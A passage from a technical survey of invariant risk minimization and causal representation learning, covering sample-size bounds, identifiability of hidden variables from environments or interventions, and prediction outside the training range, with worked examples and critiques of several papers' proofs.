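and the combination $w_2 - \theta_2w_1 \approx (1-\theta_2)\,\mu_c$ contains no environmental signal. If $\theta_2$ is positive, this combination gives the first environment's examples negative weight, which an interpolating classifier cannot do. Fresh data in the second stage are essential because each first-stage classifier fits its own examples largely through their noise. On new examples that advantage disappears, so the difference between environments becomes visible again. The second stage also has only two weights to choose, too few to memorise anything.

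The impossibility result shows that, for given sample sizes, there are problems in which interpolation precludes invariance. It does not show this for every problem, and its proof uses a dimension that grows at least like $N^2$. When both environments have equally many examples, the result requires $\theta_2$ to be at least about $-0.01$, which excludes training data in which the second environment clearly reverses the environmental signal. The result covers every $\theta_2$ only if the first environment has at least about 4,600 times as many examples as the second. Such constants usually reflect the proof technique more than the true threshold.

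Wald and colleagues expect that rules that fail in this simple linear setting will also fail in more complicated ones. This is plausible for networks that behave like linear models on fixed features, but the theorem does not cover networks that learn their features. It also does not show whether a particular method interpolates. In their simulations, several popular invariance methods interpolated when there were more parameters than examples. In practice, it is better to measure invariance on data that the model has not fitted.

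### How many examples are enough

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues compare how much data ERM and IRM need in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2021). They relax the IRMv1 condition so that the gradient only has to be within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of zero. They bound the number of examples after which the trained predictor has nearly the same loss in new environments as the predictor that solves the relaxed problem with unlimited data.

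Their comparison depends on what changes between environments. If only the distribution of the inputs shifts, ERM and IRM approach the same predictor and need similar amounts of data, so neither is clearly better. If there are hidden common causes, or features that the label causes, ERM remains biased however much data it has, while IRM can come close to the desired predictor with a finite sample. According to Kamath and colleagues, the paper also argues that IRM can have an advantage only if the inputs from different environments overlap substantially. Rosenfeld and colleagues' ball predictor relies on there being little overlap.

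Such a bound controls only sampling error. In the two-bit example with $\alpha = 0.1$, more data would bring the predictor closer to one that uses colour.

Two preprints from September 2026 claim guarantees for small samples and few environments, but for ordinary training on pooled data rather than IRM. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, considers binary classification with $E$ environments of $N$ examples each. The loss lies between 0 and $M$, and the set of classifiers has a finite VC dimension $D$, a standard measure of flexibility. A margin condition with constant $m$ requires any classifier that often disagrees with the best one to have a noticeably higher loss. Each environment may have its own best classifier.

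The claimed result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average training loss of the pooled ERM classifier exceeds that of the environments' own best classifiers by at most

$$\sqrt2\,M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{EN}} + \frac{\kappa D}{mN},$$

where $\kappa$ grows only logarithmically with $N$. From this, Zheng derives a rule for dataset design: the number of examples needed per environment falls in proportion to $1/E$, down to a fixed minimum.

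The bound is false under these assumptions. Suppose that every label is 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and that the only classifiers are "always 1" and "always 0". All the conditions hold and each environment has a perfect classifier, but the pooled classifier is wrong on half of all the examples for every $N$, while the claimed bound goes to zero as $N$ grows. The proof assumes that a single classifier for all environments fits the training data at least as well as a separate one for each, but the reverse is true. If all environments share a best classifier, the bound holds but is trivial, because the pooled ERM classifier by definition fits the training data at least as well as the shared one.

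The second preprint, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026), adds a penalty $\lambda\|h\|^2$ on the size of the predictor $h$. Zheng assumes that $h$ belongs to a kernel space (a class of smooth functions with a well-defined size) and that the loss is convex, bounded and changes at a limited rate. The argument also requires *stability*, meaning that replacing all the data of one environment changes the pooled training loss of $h$ by at most $\beta$. Zheng claims that the expected loss on the training environments then exceeds the observed loss by at most $\beta\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2EN)}$.

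This is too small by a factor of $E\sqrt{N}$, which is 300 for three environments of 10,000 examples each. The standard inequality that the proof uses gives $\beta\sqrt{E\ln(1/\delta)/2}$. The error arises because the proof scales up the deviation as if it referred to a sum over all examples, but $\beta$ already refers to the average. The inequality also requires a predictor fixed in advance, whereas the paper applies it to one trained on the same data.

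Even with correct proofs, neither result would address the problem that IRM is meant to solve. For a new environment, both bounds add at least $2\sqrt2\,M$ times the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the training and test distributions, which ranges from 0 to about 0.83. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, with $\beta_e = 0.1$ and $0.2$ in training and $0.9$ at test time, this term alone is about $1.6M$. The loss cannot exceed $M$, so both bounds are vacuous for the kind of shift that motivates invariant prediction.

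### Which solution training reaches

Gradient descent makes small steps from a starting point and may stop at a *local* minimum, a solution better than its neighbours but not the best overall. With IRMv1, a single feature is enough to produce this situation. Take the colour sign alone, with the correlations 0.6 and 0.5 from the example above, and the predictor $uX_2$. The average IRMv1 penalty is

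$$u^2\big[(u-0.55)^2 + 0.0025\big].$$

The penalty is zero at $u = 0$, rises to a peak near 0.28, and falls to a second low point near 0.545, close to the ERM solution of 0.55. The second low point occurs because the gradient is also nearly zero where the two environments almost agree on the best coefficient.

For a penalty weight above about 200, the global minimum of the full objective is close to $u = 0$. Gradient descent reaches it when started at zero. If it starts at the ERM solution and takes small steps, $u$ stays near 0.545, however large the weight. It avoids getting stuck there only if the best coefficients vary more across environments, with a standard deviation above about 35% of their mean.

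The starting point matters in practice because the usual training schedule for Colored MNIST keeps the penalty weight at 1 for the first 50 to 250 steps before raising it to between 100 and a million. This gives the network time to move towards the ERM solution. With more than one feature, training may be able to escape such a trap. In the original Colored MNIST problem, adding a little of the shape sign at the colour-only trap lowers the penalty, so training can leave it.

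The formula for the penalty is a special case of the expansion in the August 2026 paper by Wang, He and Cui, which borrows Landau's theory of phase transitions from physics. That theory describes how an ordered state, such as magnetisation, appears or vanishes as the temperature changes. Here the coefficient of a feature corresponds to the magnetisation, and the penalty weight to the temperature. In the two-parameter model described earlier, the IRMv1 penalty starts at fourth order in the parameters, so near zero it acts like the penalty on the squared coefficient, which shrinks a feature without removing it. The next term is sixth-order and has the opposite sign, and Wang, He and Cui predict that the effect of IRMv1 may change suddenly or even reverse as the penalty weight grows.

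The theory describes the stable states near the transition where a feature first appears, and how quickly gradient descent returns to such a state after a small disturbance. It does not determine which of several distant solutions an ordinary run from random starting values will reach. For larger networks, its predictions are also only approximate away from the transition.

Within this scope, the experiments support the theory. In small networks with both stable and environmental features, IRMv1 responded irregularly to the penalty weight, as predicted. With 256 examples per environment, increasing the penalties began to damage the stable features earlier than with 8,192. Wang, He and Cui attribute this to sampling noise, which makes stable features appear to differ between environments.

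## Recovering hidden variables from observations

The guarantees for tabular data could be extended to photographs in two steps. The first reconstructs the hidden variables from the pictures. The second treats those variables as columns of a table and uses invariant causal prediction, or any other method for tabular data, to look for the ones with a stable relation to the label. The first step is possible only if the data determine the hidden variables.

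A model of the data consists of a distribution for the hidden variables and an observation map; write $\theta$ for the two together. The model is *identifiable* if no other model in its class gives the same distribution of observations:

$$p_\theta(x) = p_{\theta'}(x) \ \text{ for all } x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta = \theta'.$$

Measuring shape on a different scale, or listing the background before the shape, makes no difference to prediction, so the hidden variables need not be recovered exactly. Theorems therefore establish identifiability *up to* a class of transformations, such as reordering and rescaling the variables. Even recovery up to an unknown invertible linear map is useful, because it turns a problem with a non-linear observation map into one with a linear map, for which guarantees exist.

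### Why independence is not enough

Let shape $z_1$ and background $z_2$ be independent standard normal variables. Turn each point $(z_1, z_2)$ about the origin by an angle $a(r)$ that depends on its distance $r$ from the origin:

$$z_1' = z_1\cos a(r) - z_2 \sin a(r), \qquad z_2' = z_1 \sin a(r) + z_2\cos a(r).$$

Every point moves along its own circle, on which the density is constant, and the map preserves area. So $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ are again independent standard normal variables. Call the map $S$. Since

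$$x = f(z) = (f\circ S^{-1})(z'),$$

the variables $z'$ with the observation map $f \circ S^{-1}$ produce exactly the same distribution of pictures as $z$ with $f$. If $a(r)$ is zero up to $r = 1$ and rises to 90° at $r = 2$, then $z_1'$ is the shape in 39% of the pictures and the background (with its sign reversed) in the 14% that lie farthest from the average. No amount of unlabelled data can show that $z_1'$ is the wrong variable.

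The same argument works for any independent continuous variables, because one can transform them into standard normal ones, apply $S$ and transform them back. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that independent factors cannot be recovered through an arbitrary non-linear map. A linear observation map leaves much less freedom, because the rotation angle must then be constant, and a constant rotation keeps the variables independent only if they are normal.

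### The environment as an auxiliary variable

A second observed variable $u$, such as the environment, the label or the time, can remove the ambiguity. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, let the distribution of the hidden variables depend on $u$ while the observation map stays the same. If $f$ is smooth and there is no noise, the log-density of a picture is

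$$\log p(x \mid u) = \log p(z \mid u) + V(x), \qquad z = f^{-1}(x),$$

where $V(x)$ accounts for how much $f$ stretches or compresses volume near $x$. $V$ may be very complicated, but it is the same for every $u$, so it disappears when one subtracts the log-density for one value of $u$ from that for another.

The Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues shows how much this subtraction achieves. Take again one invariant feature with $\mu_c = 1$, two environmental features with means $(3,1)$, $(1,3)$ and $(2,-1)$ in three environments, balanced labels and unit variances, but let $f$ be any smooth injective map. Subtracting the log-densities of the two classes in environment $e$ gives

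$$h_e(x) = \log p(x \mid y = 1, e) - \log p(x \mid y=-1, e) = 2z_c + 2\,\mu_e\cdot z_e.$$

This is the log-odds of the best classifier for environment $e$, which the learner can estimate from the pictures. A weighted sum of the three classifiers then cancels the environmental features:

$$-\tfrac{7}{6}\,h_1(x) + \tfrac{5}{6}\,h_2(x) + \tfrac{4}{3}\,h_3(x) = 2z_c.$$

The result is the optimal invariant predictor. The learner looks for three weights that add up to 1 and give the weighted sum the same class means in every environment. Khemakhem and colleagues do not discuss this example, but it uses only their subtraction. The example needs $d_e + 1$ environments, the same number as with a linear observation map.

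The calculation also works in the earlier example with 200 environments and 100 environmental features, where the ball predictor nearly satisfies the IRM penalty and then fails. The two results are compatible because the calculation requires the exact log-odds at every input, including regions where an environment produces practically no data. A classifier trained on a realistic sample can be wrong in those regions without increasing its training loss, and the ball predictor uses the environmental features in those same regions. The training distributions thus contain enough information to find the invariant predictor, but a finite sample may not, unless something restricts the form of the classifiers.

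### The variability condition

The general theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues covers $n$ hidden variables that are independent of one another given $u$. Each follows an exponential-family distribution, so that

$$p(z \mid u) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)}\,\exp\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big].$$

The functions $T_{ij}$ and $Q_i$ do not depend on $u$, and $Z_i(u)$ normalises the density, so $u$ affects the density only through the parameters $\lambda_{ij}$. For a normal variable whose mean and variance both change with $u$, $k = 2$ and the two functions $T_{ij}$ are $z_i$ and $z_i^2$.

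The *variability condition* requires $nk + 1$ values $u_0, \dots, u_{nk}$ for which the matrix $L$ with columns $\lambda(u_m) - \lambda(u_0)$ is invertible. Five normal variables with changing means and variances need 11 environments, and 100 such variables need 201.

Now let a second model, with hidden variables $\tilde z$, fit the data equally well. Subtracting the log-density for $u_0$ from each of the others in both models gives $nk$ equations,

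$$L^\top T(z) = \tilde L^\top\, \tilde T(\tilde z) + b,$$

and inverting $L^\top$ yields $T(z) = A\,\tilde T(\tilde z) + c$ for some matrix $A$ and vectors $b$ and $c$.

In the normal case with $k=2$, a short argument finishes the proof. Each $z_i$ and each $z_i^2$ is a sum of terms in $\tilde z_j$ and $\tilde z_j^2$. If $z_i$ contained a square, $z_i^2$ would contain a fourth power, and if $z_i$ contained two different variables, $z_i^2$ would contain their product. The sum has no such terms, so each $z_i$ equals a single $\tilde z_j$ up to shift and scale. Khemakhem and colleagues prove similar results for other distributions. If the variables are normal and only their means change, the equations contain no squares and $A$ can mix the variables, so the recovery is only linear.

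The variability condition is awkward for invariant prediction because it generally requires the environments to change the distribution of every hidden variable, including the causes of the label. The label's dependence on those causes may still be invariant. If $u$ is the environment alone, a hidden variable with the same distribution in every environment contributes rows of zeros to $L$, which is then not invertible. Including a binary label in $u$ does not help when $k>1$ if the variable's distribution within each class never changes, because its $k$ rows are then multiples of one another. The Gaussian model defines the invariant features as having fixed distributions within each class. The worked example avoided the problem because it had a single invariant feature and known, equal variances, so that $k=1$.

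Khemakhem and colleagues fit the model with a variational autoencoder, in which one neural network (the encoder) estimates the hidden variables and another (the decoder) reconstructs the input from them. They prove that this method finds the right model, up to the stated transformations, if there is unlimited data, the encoder can represent the true distribution of $z$ given $x$ and $u$, and training reaches the best possible value of its objective. On simulated time series with five hidden variables and 40 segments of 1,000 observations, the recovered variables had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. Three autoencoders that did not use the segment labels failed to recover them. The published paper also claimed identifiability for discrete observations, but they later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim, so the theorem does not cover text.

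### Non-linear IRM in three phases

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Lu, Wu, Hernández-Lobato and Schölkopf, builds a complete prediction method on this foundation. It makes four assumptions about the causal structure:

- Every hidden variable depends on the label, the environment or both.
- The causal graph has no cycles.
- The input depends on the hidden variables in the same way everywhere and on nothing else except independent noise.
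- The label given its direct causes has the same distribution in every environment.

There must also be no unrecorded common causes.

One change to the autoencoder is necessary. Two independent causes of the label become dependent once the label is known. For example, if $y$ is the sum of two hidden causes and noise, all independent with variance 1, the causes have correlation 0 overall but $-0.5$ among examples with the same $y$. The factorised density above excludes such dependence. Lu and colleagues therefore allow

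$$p(z \mid y, e) = \frac{Q(z)}{Z(y,e)}\exp\big[T(z)\cdot\lambda(y,e)\big],$$

where $T$ contains at least two functions of each individual variable, as well as the outputs of a neural network that can represent dependence between variables.

The method then has three phases:

1. Fit the autoencoder, with the label and the environment together as the auxiliary variable, and use its encoder to estimate $z$ for each training example.
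2. Test every pair of recovered variables for dependence, with and without conditioning on the label. Pairs whose dependence increases count as direct causes.
3. Fit a predictor of the label from those causes by ordinary training. For a new picture, whose label is unknown, search for the hidden values that best reproduce it through the decoder, and apply the predictor to the causes among them.

The identifiability theorem requires $K+1$ distinct pairs of label and environment whose parameters differ in linearly independent ways, where $K$ is the total number of functions in $T$. Under these conditions, the hidden variables can be recovered up to reordering and a separate transformation of each. If the label takes enough values, one environment is enough. By Proposition 1, the resulting predictor is optimal over all possible environments, given unlimited data.

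The second phase is weaker than this conclusion requires. Lu and colleagues claim that dependence increases after conditioning only if both variables are causes. Consider

$$y = z_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad z_2 = y - 0.8\,z_1 + \eta,$$

where $z_1$, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent with variance 1. Here $z_2$ is an effect of the label. Its correlation with $z_1$ is 0.14 overall and $-0.49$ given $y$, because the direct influence of $z_1$ on $z_2$ largely cancels the influence through $y$. The rule would count $z_2$ as a cause. The four assumptions allow this graph, and small changes to the coefficients leave the result intact, so Proposition 1 needs a further assumption that excludes such cases.

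### What the experiments show

Lu and colleagues tested the method on simulated regression data and on three image datasets. The last column gives a reference value for each problem.

| Test | ERM | IRM | Lu and colleagues | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, non-linear map (squared error) | 220.8 | 149.6 | 28.2 | 1.0 (always predict zero) |
| Colored MNIST (accuracy) | 10.5% | 62.8% | 68.8% | 71.4% (ERM without colour) |
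| Colored Fashion MNIST (accuracy) | 22.5% | 55.3% | 73.6% | 74.7% (ERM without colour) |
| VLCS photographs (accuracy) | 77.4% | 78.1% | 81.8% | – |

On the simulated data, the new method had by far the lowest error of the methods compared, but its error was still 28 times what always predicting zero would give (about 1, because the target has variance 1). Replacing its autoencoder with an ordinary one raised the error to 1,175. When the observation map was linear, the new method's test error was 1.0, no better than predicting zero, while ERM and IRM had almost no error. These results show an improvement over methods that failed badly, but not successful prediction in the new environment.

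The image results are much better, but the theorem does not explain them. Colored MNIST has two labels and two training environments, which gives four label-environment pairs. With the ten hidden variables that Lu and colleagues used, the theorem requires at least 21 pairs, and even two hidden variables would require five. Digit shapes also have the same distribution within each class in both environments, which violates the variability condition regardless of the number of pairs. VLCS has five classes in four collections of photographs. Training on three collections gives 15 pairs, enough for at most seven hidden variables. The method may work well outside the theorem's conditions, but its accuracy there is not evidence for the theorem.

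### Invariance by itself does not identify the causes

Changes in the distribution of the inputs make the hidden variables identifiable here. An invariant relation to the label is not enough to identify them, because the final predictor can undo any invertible map $\Psi$ applied to them.

One might hope that a linear relation between the causes and the label would restrict $\Psi$ to linear maps. Bing and colleagues prove that it restricts only one direction. Let $y = z_1 + z_2 + \varepsilon$, and let the learned variables be

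$$s = z_1 + z_2, \qquad t = (z_1 - z_2)^3.$$

The label is still a linear function of the learned variables, $y = s + \varepsilon$, and $(s,t)$ determines $(z_1,z_2)$. But neither learned variable is a scalar multiple of a cause, and $t$ is not a linear combination of the causes. With $d$ causes, requiring the label to be linear leaves $d-1$ dimensions unrestricted in this way. Several labels that depend on the causes in different ways could remove this freedom, but Bing and colleagues note that this would not use invariance.

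The paper adds that the ambiguity is harmless for robust prediction. Recovering every hidden variable is therefore sufficient for invariant prediction but not necessary. Separating the invariant features as a group from the environmental ones would be enough, even without distinguishing the variables within each group.

### Experiments on the hidden variables

Some data come from deliberate interventions, for example when a biologist silences one gene at a time. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) shows that such data can replace assumptions about the distribution of the hidden variables. Its main results assume that $f$ is an injective polynomial of known degree $p$. The input must also have enough columns, at least 286 for ten hidden variables and degree 3.

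If the learned decoder is a polynomial of the same degree, each learned variable is a linear function of the true ones plus a constant. For example, with one hidden variable and $p=2$, both $\hat z$ and $\hat z^2$ are at most quadratic in $z$, so $\hat z$ must be linear. This step needs no labels or environments, only that the hidden values fill some region of the space. A polynomial observation map thus reduces to a linear one before invariant prediction begins, and the linear theorems apply with the same number of environments as before.

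An intervention that holds one hidden variable $z_i$ at a fixed value identifies that variable. The learner requires one output of the encoder to be constant on the interventional data. This output has the form

$$\hat z_k = a\cdot z_{-i} + c\,z_i + b,$$

where $z_{-i}$ stands for all the other variables. These still vary in every direction, so the output can be constant only if $a = 0$, and it is therefore $z_i$ up to shift and scale. The learner need not know which variable the intervention fixed, or at what value. Ahuja and colleagues point out that a subset of photographs with one background colour also counts as such a data set. For a general smooth map, one fixed value per variable is no longer enough. Many are necessary, and even then the recovery is approximate.

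By contrast, *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) allows the observation map to be any injective, differentiable function with a well-behaved inverse, but requires the $d$ hidden variables to follow a linear causal model with Gaussian noise. The learner receives one data set without interventions and further data sets in which an intervention changes the mechanism of a single hidden variable. Each hidden variable must be targeted at least once, but the learner isn't told which variable each intervention targets.

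The proof begins with the same subtraction as before. For Gaussian hidden variables, the difference between the log-densities of an interventional data set and the ordinary one is a quadratic function of $z$:

$$\log p_i(x) - \log p_0(x) = \tfrac12\, z^\top(\Theta_0 - \Theta_i)\,z + \text{linear terms} + \text{constant},$$

where $\Theta$ is the inverse covariance matrix of the hidden variables. If the interventions cover all the variables, these functions determine $z$ up to an invertible linear map. If each intervention also cuts its target off from the target's causes, the data determine the variables up to order and scale, along with the causal graph. If the interventions only modify the influence of the causes, the graph is no longer identifiable, though its ancestor relations usually are.

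This second, weaker case may be good enough for prediction, because the linear recovery still holds. The requirement that the interventions cover every variable is more restrictive. Environments that change only the backgrounds of photographs do not meet it, and Buchholz and colleagues show by counterexample that identifiability can fail without it.

### Environments that nobody designed

Hospitals and countries usually differ in several hidden variables at once. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows for such differences. No environment has to remove the influence of a variable's causes, and the learner does not need to know what changed. The observation map can be any smooth map with a smooth inverse. Each hidden variable is a function of its direct causes plus Gaussian noise, and both the function and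 the noise may depend on the environment. The functions cannot all be linear in every environment, so the theorem does not cover the models of Buchholz and colleagues.

The proof extends the comparison of log-densities to third derivatives. Mixed second derivatives show which variables are directly related once all the others are known, but not which is the cause. A variable without effects appears in the log-density only in a term that is quadratic in its own value, so differentiating twice with respect to that variable leaves a constant, and any further derivative is zero. The procedure uses this to find a variable without effects, records its direct causes, and repeats the search among the remaining variables.

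The result is the complete causal graph, and each recovered variable is a function of the true one and possibly some of its direct causes. The price is a large number of environments. The theorem requires at least

$$3n + 3M + \Delta - 2s + 1,$$

where $M$ and $\Delta$ count the links and triangles in the graph of directly related variables, and $s$ is the number of variables without effects. The table compares the requirements for ten hidden variables.

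| Theorem | Observation map | Hidden variables | Data needed for ten of them | Recovery up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khemakhem and colleagues | injective | normal, independent given the environment | 21 environments | order, shift and scale |
| Ahuja and colleagues | polynomial | any distribution that fills a region | ordinary data and 10 sets with one variable held fixed | order, shift and scale |
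| Buchholz and colleagues | injective, smooth | linear Gaussian causal model | ordinary data and 10 interventions that cut off causes | order and scale |
| Ng and colleagues | injective, smooth | non-linear causal model, Gaussian noise | 56 environments for a causal chain, 284 if all pairs are linked | order and mixing with some direct causes |

Ng and colleagues again exclude hidden variables that never change, because they require sufficient change between environments in every group of variables that includes all its own ancestors. When the group is a single variable and its ancestors, the variance of that variable's noise must differ between environments. Their simulations use only three hidden variables. Plots of the recovered values against the true ones agree with the theorem, but they do not show how the method performs on images or with dozens of environments.

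*TRACE* (2026) instead considers time series in which the hidden variables at one moment depend on those at the previous moment, and this dependence differs between domains. With enough variation in these transitions, it recovers each variable up to order and an increasing or decreasing transformation. It also replaces the abstract condition on variability with one that is easier to check, that the differences between the domains' transition matrices are linearly independent. The result applies to video or patient histories but not to the cow problem, because a single photograph has no previous moment.

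*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) assumes instead that the hidden variables are discrete, with values such as "cow" or "camel", and that each observed variable depends on only a few of them. The argument for discrete variables is that if the data determine a continuous variable only up to a transformation, its numerical value has no stable meaning. The second assumption is a substantial restriction for raw images, where moving the animal can change almost any pixel.

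A training objective can also have a unique solution without identifying the hidden variables. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* separates features shared across conditions from features specific to each, and proves that its objective has a single optimum. The proof holds the generative model fixed and varies only the encoders and an auxiliary classifier. The shared features have the same standard normal distribution in every condition, so one can rotate them and adjust the rest of the model to match, as in the unlabelled case. The method may still separate the shared features from the specific ones, which would be enough for prediction, but the uniqueness result does not prove that it does.

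*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) makes the most ambitious recent claims. It does not assume the causal structure in advance, and claims that the data identify the correct structure, even from a finite sample, with bounds on the error in new environments. In its experiments, the weight of the invariance penalty was chosen by accuracy on the test domain. A user without labelled data from the new environment cannot do this, so the reported accuracies are an optimistic guide to the method's performance in use.

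## Prediction outside the range of the training data

A predictor that uses only the right features, $z_c$, can still fail in a new environment, because the training data may not show how $z_c$ relates to the label at values that never occurred. This failure is separate from the one in the 2020 failure theorem, which concerns predictors that rely on environmental features.

Suppose the only invariant feature, $z_c$, lies between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ in every training environment, and the mean label is $\sin z_c$. The first five terms of the sine's Taylor series form a polynomial of degree 9 that stays within 0.007 of the sine on this range. At $z_c = 2\pi$, the sine is 0 but the polynomial is 11.9. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) opens with this example and notes that, for any finite training range, infinitely many processes agree within any chosen tolerance on that range but differ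 arbitrarily outside it. Adding to the sine a smooth function that is zero throughout the training range makes the agreement exact. The sine and the modified function both satisfy the IRM constraint, since both use only the invariant feature and match the mean label exactly in every training environment.

More data of the same kind would not help. *Position* (2026) proves that if two models produce the same training distribution but different answers to some question, any estimator is wrong with probability at least one half under at least one of them, whatever the sample size.

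Linear functions avoid the problem because two points determine a line everywhere, and $d+1$ points in general position determine a linear function of $d$ inputs. But this certainty comes from assuming that the true function is linear. *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) illustrates this with a straight line fitted to quadratic data. If $y = x^2$ and $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the best-fitting line is $x - \tfrac16$. This line is unique, but at $x = 10$ it predicts 9.8 instead of 100.

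### When the causal function minimises worst-case risk

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, treat the two failures separately. Their model has observed inputs $X$, a hidden common cause $H$ of the inputs and the label, and an external variable $A$, such as the environment:

$$X = g(A) + h_2(H, \varepsilon_X), \qquad Y = f(X) + \xi_Y, \qquad \xi_Y = h_1(H, \varepsilon_Y).$$

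New environments arise from interventions on $X$ or $A$, which leave the equation for $Y$ unchanged. The squared error of the causal function $f$ is therefore the variance of $\xi_Y$ in every environment. If at least one possible intervention makes $X$ independent of $H$, then $X$ carries no information about $\xi_Y$ in that environment. No predictor can have a smaller error there than $f$, so $f$ minimises the worst-case risk.

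Without such an intervention, another function may be better. Let $H$ and $\varepsilon_X$ be independent standard normal variables, with $X = H + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y = X + H$, so that $f(X) = X$. If a new environment shifts $X$ by a constant $s$, the rule $\hat Y = bX$ has the risk

$$(2-b)^2 + (b-1)^2(1+s^2).$$

| Rule | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, $b = 1.5$ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 25.5 |
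| Best for shifts up to 1, $b = 4/3$ | 0.56 | 0.67 | 11.7 |
| Causal function, $b = 1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The compromise is a better choice than the causal function if we know that shifts never exceed 1, but it can be far worse if they do. Christiansen and colleagues prove that for linear functions, the causal function is the only minimax solution when interventions can make $X$ vary without limit in every direction.

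### Inputs that never occurred in training

The *support* of $X$ is the set of values around which data can occur. Christiansen and colleagues show that if the training distribution determines $f$ on the training support, prediction can generalise to interventions that keep $X$ within that support, even if $f$ is non-linear. The result also requires limits on how the interventions may involve $H$.

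If $f$ can be any continuous function, the result fails for interventions that extend the support to a new region. For every predictor and every number $c$, there is a model with the same training distribution under which the predictor's worst-case risk is at least $c$ above the best achievable. The proof constructs this model by changing $f$ only outside the training support.

The remedy is to restrict $f$ to a class of functions in which any two that agree on the support agree everywhere. Polynomials of a fixed degree qualify if the support contains enough points. Differentiable functions that continue as straight lines beyond the support also qualify, and Christiansen and colleagues use this class for a practical estimator. A weaker restriction gives an approximate guarantee. If the slope of $f$ never exceeds $K$ in absolute value and new inputs lie at most $\delta$ from the support, two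 candidates that agree on the support can differ by at most $2\delta K$ at a new input. If all the interventions also make $X$ independent of $H$, the worst-case squared error is within $4\delta^2K^2$ of the best possible. With $K = 1$, this bound on the excess error is 0.04 for $\delta = 0.1$ and 100 for $\delta = 5$.

Knowing that $f$ is linear is not always enough when a common cause is present. If $A$ takes new values and its effect $g$ on the inputs can be any continuous function, we cannot tell how far the inputs will move, and so cannot choose the right compromise between ERM and the causal function. Any predictor other than $f$ may then do arbitrarily badly. The same problem arises when $A$ is the name of a hospital, because we cannot infer from a new hospital's name where its inputs will lie.

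### New combinations of familiar values

Often each feature stays within its range in the training data, but the features occur in new combinations. *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) gives the example of predicting lightning from weather data. On the west coast of the United States, the rainy season falls in the cold months, which is less true on the east coast. Training data from the west coast therefore include high temperatures and heavy rain, but rarely together.

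Their restriction is that the function is additive,

$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k),$$

where each $f_i$ may be any function of its own feature. The following table illustrates what this achieves, with invented storm scores. The training data contain the five plain entries, and additivity determines the four in italics.

| | Low rain | Medium rain | High rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | *0* | 1 | 4 |
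| Medium temperature | 1 | 2 | *5* |
| High temperature | 3 | *4* | *7* |

For hot, wet days the score is $3 - 1 + 2 - 1 + 4 = 7$, because the intermediate terms cancel. Each known entry in the calculation shares a row or column with the next. Without the entry in the middle, the known entries would fall into two groups with no row or column in common. The score for hot, wet days would then be undetermined, because one could raise the effects of medium and high temperature by any amount and lower the effect of low rain by the same amount without changing any known entry.

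Dong and Ma measure how much errors can grow between the training distribution $P$ and a new distribution $Q$ by the ratio

$$\tau = \sup_{h}\ \frac{\text{average of } h(x)^2 \text{ under } Q}{\text{average of } h(x)^2 \text{ under } P},$$

where $h$ is the difference between any two additive functions. If the truth is additive, a model's squared error on $Q$ is at most $\tau$ times its squared error on $P$. For two discrete features they prove that

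$$\tau \le \frac{2}{\lambda_2}\ \max_{i,\,t}\ \frac{Q(x_i = t)}{P(x_i = t)}.$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_2$ measures how strongly the observed combinations are linked, and it is zero when they fall into separate groups. If the five known entries in the table are equally common, $\lambda_2 \approx 0.19$. In an environment with only hot, wet days, the theorem limits the growth of the squared error to a factor of 52. The true worst case is a factor of 25, which occurs when the errors in all five entries add up.

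For continuous features, $\tau \le d/\lambda_{\min}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix in training. This bound requires each pair of features to be jointly Gaussian and each single feature to have the same distribution in the training and test data. For two features, the bound is 20 if their correlation is 0.9 and 200 if it is 0.99. Linear models need a similar condition on the correlations, so an additive non-linear model can predict on new combinations of features almost as well as a linear one.

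Additivity is a strong assumption, and it is doubtful in the lightning example because heat and moisture may reinforce each other. Dong and Ma also allow arbitrary interactions within each of two groups of features, provided that the joint distribution of each whole group stays the same. The class of functions cannot grow much further because, under mild conditions, when $Q$ puts mass outside the support of $P$, there are two-layer neural networks that agree perfectly on $P$ but differ greatly on $Q$.

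### New interventions and the noise that makes them predictable

Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, start from hidden variables. An action $A$, such as a dose, changes the hidden variables $Z$, which produce both the observations $X$ and the label:

$$Z = M_0A + V, \qquad X = g_0(Z), \qquad Y = \ell(Z) + U.$$

The task is to predict the average label under an action outside the range tried in training. The functions $g_0$ and $\ell$ may be non-linear, and the noise terms $U$ and $V$ may depend on each other but not on $A$. The essential restrictions are that the action has a linear effect on $Z$ and that the noise $V$ can take any value.

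The average label under an action $a$ is $\mathbb{E}[\ell(M_0a + V)]$, and the training data contain information about $\ell$, $M_0$ and the distribution of $V$. Regressing $Y$ on $A$ is not enough to predict this average for untried actions, because models that give the same regression on the tried actions can give different results elsewhere. If $Z$ were observed, a linear regression of $Z$ on $A$ would give $M_0$ and hence $V$. A regression of $Y$ on a function of $Z$ plus a function of $V$ would then separate $\ell$ from the part of $U$ that depends on $V$.

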